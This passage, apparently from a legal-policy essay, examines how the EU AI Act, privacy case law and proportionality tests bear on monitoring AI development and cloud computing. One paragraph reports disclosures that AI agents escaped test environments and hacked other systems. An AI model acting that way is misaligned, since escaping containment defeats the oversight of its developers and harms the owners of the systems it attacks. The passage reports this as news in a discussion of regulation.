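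These powers cover providers, who develop a model and place it on the market. A person running a downloaded model at home is not a provider. Fine-tuning could in theory make someone one, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines use a threshold of about a third of the computing that went into the original model. For a model of 10^25 operations, a home graphics card performing 10^14 operations a second would need:

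(10^25 ÷ 3) ÷ 10^14 ≈ 3.3×10^10 seconds, or about a thousand years.

The Act may also not apply to a company that trains a large model in its own building and keeps it there. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Act's preamble would generally leave out a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights in the EU. These provisions do not require cloud companies to report the customers who rent their chips. The Act therefore gives the Commission deep access to models that companies sell, but does little to help it find secret ones.

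The scope of the research exemption may soon matter. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, said the Commission was planning to open formal investigations of the two companies, possibly that month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption puts such testing outside the Act. The Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise for models already on sale, because they treat a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run.

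### Weighing the danger

| Measure | United States | Canada | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing a home from outside | Thermal imaging is a search | Thermal imaging was not a search in 2004 | In Germany, measuring a home computer's radiation intrudes on the home |
| Naming the person behind an internet address | Subpoena | Judicial authorisation | A clear law with safeguards |
| Secretly entering a home computer | Ordinarily a warrant, whatever the crime | Ordinarily a warrant | In Germany, a judge's order and a grave danger or crime |
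| Making providers weaken encryption for everyone | Undecided | Undecided; Bill C-22 pending | Disproportionate for private messages |

American officials do not have to justify monitoring under the Fourth Amendment if it is not a search, whereas European governments have to justify even minor collection of personal data. They might easily justify collecting a list of customers' names and chip-hours, as in *Breyer*, but they would need a published law and limits on how officials used the list.

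European courts also openly consider how serious the danger is. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that governments may not make telecom companies keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. If a government faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, it may require this, but only for a limited time and subject to independent review. A government that could prove such a threat from AI might use similar grounds to defend temporary logging of all large computing jobs.

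After the attacks of 11 September 2001, police in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia collected records on more than five million people and filtered them for male students and former students with Muslim backgrounds. About 11,000 names remained, and the search is not known to have exposed any hidden terrorists. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court held that the tense general situation since the attacks could not justify the search, and that police needed specific facts indicating a danger. By the same reasoning, warnings that AI could one day help someone build a weapon would not justify searching every cloud customer's records.

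American judges do some of this weighing in special-needs cases, such as those on drug tests and roadblocks, but only after they have found a search. The European method suits AI better in one respect, because a government can rely on strong evidence of danger without having to argue that its monitoring was never a search. But it is less predictable. Officers can learn from *Kyllo* not to point a thermal camera at a house, but if they are told to act proportionately, they may not find out for years whether a court agrees that they did.

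Proving a privacy violation doesn't always keep the evidence out. In *Khan v. United Kingdom* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights found that police had violated Article 8 by secretly recording a drug suspect without a legal basis, but that his trial was still fair, even though the recording was the main evidence against him. Canadian judges exclude such evidence if admitting it would bring the administration of justice into disrepute. Bykovets got a new trial, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2024).
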